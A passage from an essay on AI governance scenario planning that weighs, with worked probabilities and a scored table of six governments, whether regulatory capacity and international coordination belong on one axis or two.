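| Strong regulators, no coordination | 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16 | 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.34 |
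| Coordination, weak regulators | 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.06 | 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.18 | 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 |
| Neither | 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 | 0.6 × 0.60 = 0.36 |
| **Mixed worlds in total** | **0.22** | **0.46** | **0.58** |

The correlation between two yes-or-no factors compares how often they occur together with how often they would do so by chance. With these probabilities, chance alone would bring strong regulators and coordination together 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the time. The formula is

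correlation = (probability of both − 0.12) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7).

The denominator of the correlation is about 0.2245. With the strong positive link, the correlation is (0.24 − 0.12) / 0.2245, or about 0.53. With no link it is zero, and with the negative link it is (0.06 − 0.12) / 0.2245, or about −0.27.

Even with a correlation of 0.53, which many researchers would call strong, more than one future in five would be mixed. With the negative link, a single axis would leave out more than half of the futures.

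The correlation also cannot be perfect here, because strong regulators are more likely than coordination. Even if coordination never happened without strong regulators, the probability of both would be only 0.3. The correlation would then be (0.3 − 0.12) / 0.2245, or about 0.80, and the world with strong regulators and no coordination would still have a 10 percent probability. Planners could reduce that to zero only by making the two starting probabilities equal.

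The result also depends on how planners define coordination. Suppose they define it as a verified limit on training, believe such a limit is impossible without strong regulators, and give it a probability of 0.05. Then no future has coordination with weak regulators. But strong regulators would still exist without coordination in 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35 of the futures, and the correlation between the two would be only about 0.28. So planners can believe that a verified limit requires strong regulators and still need two axes.

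### Six governments in December 2026

Scoring present governments can show whether mixed cases are realistic, though it can't settle whether planners should use one axis or two. The scores below are judgements on a three-point scale. For regulatory capacity, "high" means a government can compel developers of capable models to act and has a body to enforce its orders, and "low" means it relies on guidance with no penalties. "Medium" covers everything in between, such as expert testers without legal power. For coordination, "high" means a government has signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, takes part in joint testing and generally supports shared rules. "Low" would mean it does little beyond signing declarations.

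In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of the US Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers. South Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, has been in force since January 2026. It puts safety duties on the developers of very large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government promised at least a year's grace before imposing fines.

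| Government | Regulatory capacity | Participation in coordination |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Medium. Expert federal testers, export controls and state laws, but only proposals in Congress for a general law, as Bullis reported | Medium. The Associated Press reported the incident channel with China, but the White House rejects global governance |
| China | High. The Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments for many public AI services | Medium. AsiaOne reported the understanding on military decisions, but China was not a founder of the testing network |
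| European Union | High. The AI Act sets computing thresholds, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, and the Commission can impose fines | High. The Dutch treaty database lists the EU as the only party to have ratified the AI treaty |
| United Kingdom | Medium. Expert testers, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes their evaluations as voluntary | High. It hosted the first global AI safety summit, signed the treaty and helped to found the testing network |
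| Japan | Low. Its 2025 AI law has no penalties | High. It signed the treaty and launched the G7's Hiroshima process, one of the forums that *Who Governs the Machine?* lists |
| South Korea | Medium. The AI Basic Act is binding, but its fines are small and delayed | Medium. It helped to found the testing network but not to write the treaty |

Japan is the clearest mixed case, because it is active in diplomacy but its law carries no penalties. China has the opposite mix, since it controls AI products at home more than it takes part in shared institutions.

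Several scores are open to dispute. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* calls British AI policy "by far the most advanced", which would support a higher score for the United Kingdom, but advanced policy and expert testers don't give officials the power to stop a release. The Government Office for Science describes the American approach as growth-first and unregulated, which would support a "low" score for the United States if the state laws didn't count. China's "high" score is generous because its rules don't cover research that stays inside a company.

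If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between the two columns is about −0.24. This figure means almost nothing, because the table has only twelve scores and two arguable changes would make the correlation positive. Raising Japan's capacity from low to medium would change it to exactly zero, and also lowering China's capacity to medium would change it to about 0.45.

The standard margin of error doesn't help either. With six cases and a correlation of −0.24, the usual 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.88 to 0.71, which includes nearly every proposed answer. Even that interval understates the uncertainty, because the formula assumes six independent cases drawn at random, and these six are large economies that negotiate with one another and copy one another's rules.

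Scenario planners want to know whether governments coordinate more in futures where regulators become stronger. Adding more countries would narrow the interval but would not answer that question, because comparing Japan with China in 2026 shows only how countries differ at one moment. Changes within a country over several years would be better evidence, but the American record is mixed. Federal requirements and support for international institutions both weakened in 2025, but in 2026 the government agreed on new talks with China without making testing compulsory.

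### When merging is defensible

None of the planning guides gives a precise test for merging two axes. A reasonable test, inferred here from the arithmetic, is to multiply the probability of each mixed world by the harm from being unprepared for it, then add the results. Planners may merge the axes if this expected harm is less than the burden of keeping a second axis.

A single governance axis would show a government department preparing for an AI emergency only two scenarios, one with strong regulators and international coordination and one with neither. Two axes would add the mixed cases, which require different preparations. With strong regulators but no coordination, the department could order its own developers to stop but would need diplomatic contacts to raise concerns about a dangerous model abroad. With coordination but weak regulators, it might receive a warning through an agreed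 channel but would need emergency legislation to give it the legal power to act.

Suppose being unprepared causes a loss of 2 units in a world with strong regulators but no coordination, and 10 units in a world with coordination but no strong regulators. Suppose also that using a second axis causes a loss of 1 unit through time, money and confusion.

| Link | Strong regulators only | Coordination only | Expected cost of merging |
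|---|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 0.16 × 2 = 0.32 | 0.06 × 10 = 0.60 | 0.92 |
| None | 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 | 0.18 × 10 = 1.80 | 2.36 |
| Negative | 0.34 × 2 = 0.68 | 0.24 × 10 = 2.40 | 3.08 |

With the strong positive link, merging the axes is just defensible, because the expected loss of 0.92 is less than 1. Most of that loss comes from the less likely mixed world, which has a probability of only 6 percent. If the loss from being unprepared for that world were 12 instead of 10, the total would rise to 1.04 and the department should keep both axes. A rule based only on probability, such as "merge if the mixed worlds' combined probability is below 25 percent", would not account for the size of that loss.

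The decision being made can matter more than either number. If an organisation would do the same thing in a mixed world as in one of the worlds it already plans for, it loses nothing by ignoring the mixed world. A charity that teaches schools about AI might run the same courses whether or not governments coordinated. A cloud company deciding where to build data centres would probably act differently. Strict national rules without coordination could mean different requirements in every country, while coordination among weak regulators might mean one lenient standard.

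Some planners need only one axis, and it doesn't have to combine national regulation with international coordination. A hospital that buys AI products, for example, mainly wants to know whether its national regulator has checked them. It could use an axis for national regulation alone, as long as the axis is labelled "national regulation" and not "governance".

Planners will seldom know the costs well enough to fill in such a table. An easier check is to write a paragraph about each mixed world and ask the decision-makers what they would do in it. If they would change nothing, the planners can probably merge the two axes, but if they disagree about who would have the authority to stop a training run, the planners need the second axis.

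A government preparing for several kinds of AI agreement will usually find it hard to justify merging the two axes. Merging assumes a strong positive link between them, for which there is little direct evidence, and scenarios that are high on one axis and low on the other require different preparations.

### Two axes with a stated link

Planners can keep both axes without assuming that the factors are independent, by stating how they think one affects the other. In the worked example, they might give coordination a 60 percent chance with strong regulators and a 10 percent chance without them. Readers would then see both mixed worlds and why the planners considered them less likely.

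The Government Office for Science similarly keeps separate axes for AI capability and adoption, and describes the link between them in words. Its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider adoption, but it warns that this could fail to happen if access is limited or if organisational and legal barriers remain. It doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is, so planners can state a link without precise probabilities. Even "Coordination is more likely if regulators are strong, but neither guarantees the other" would be better than a merged axis, though it gives readers less to check than probabilities would.

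Planners who link strong regulators to international agreement should explain why they expect the two to occur together. If they think strong regulators make a country's promises credible, a country could improve the chance of an agreement by building a strong regulator. If they expect an accident to lead to both, building a regulator would not improve that chance, and the scenario should include the accident. Planners should also specify the agreement, since an incident channel and a verified training limit depend on regulators to very different degrees.

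The stories for the four quadrants can differ in length. With the strong positive link, planners might write full stories for the three quadrants with probabilities of 54, 24 and 16 percent, and a single page on coordination with weak regulators, which has a probability of 6 percent. The emergency department would give that page more attention than its probability alone justifies, because being unprepared for that outcome is so harmful.

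Because the link is an opinion, planners should also test their plan under at least one other assumption. They could assume no link, which raises the mixed worlds from 22 to 46 percent, and see whether they would still choose the same plan. They can also decide in advance what would change their minds. If Congress gave a federal regulator binding powers in 2027 and talks with China then stalled, planners who had expected regulators to help would have reason to lower the 60 percent. They could do that without redrawing the axes, whereas a team with one merged axis would have no scenario that fit this outcome.
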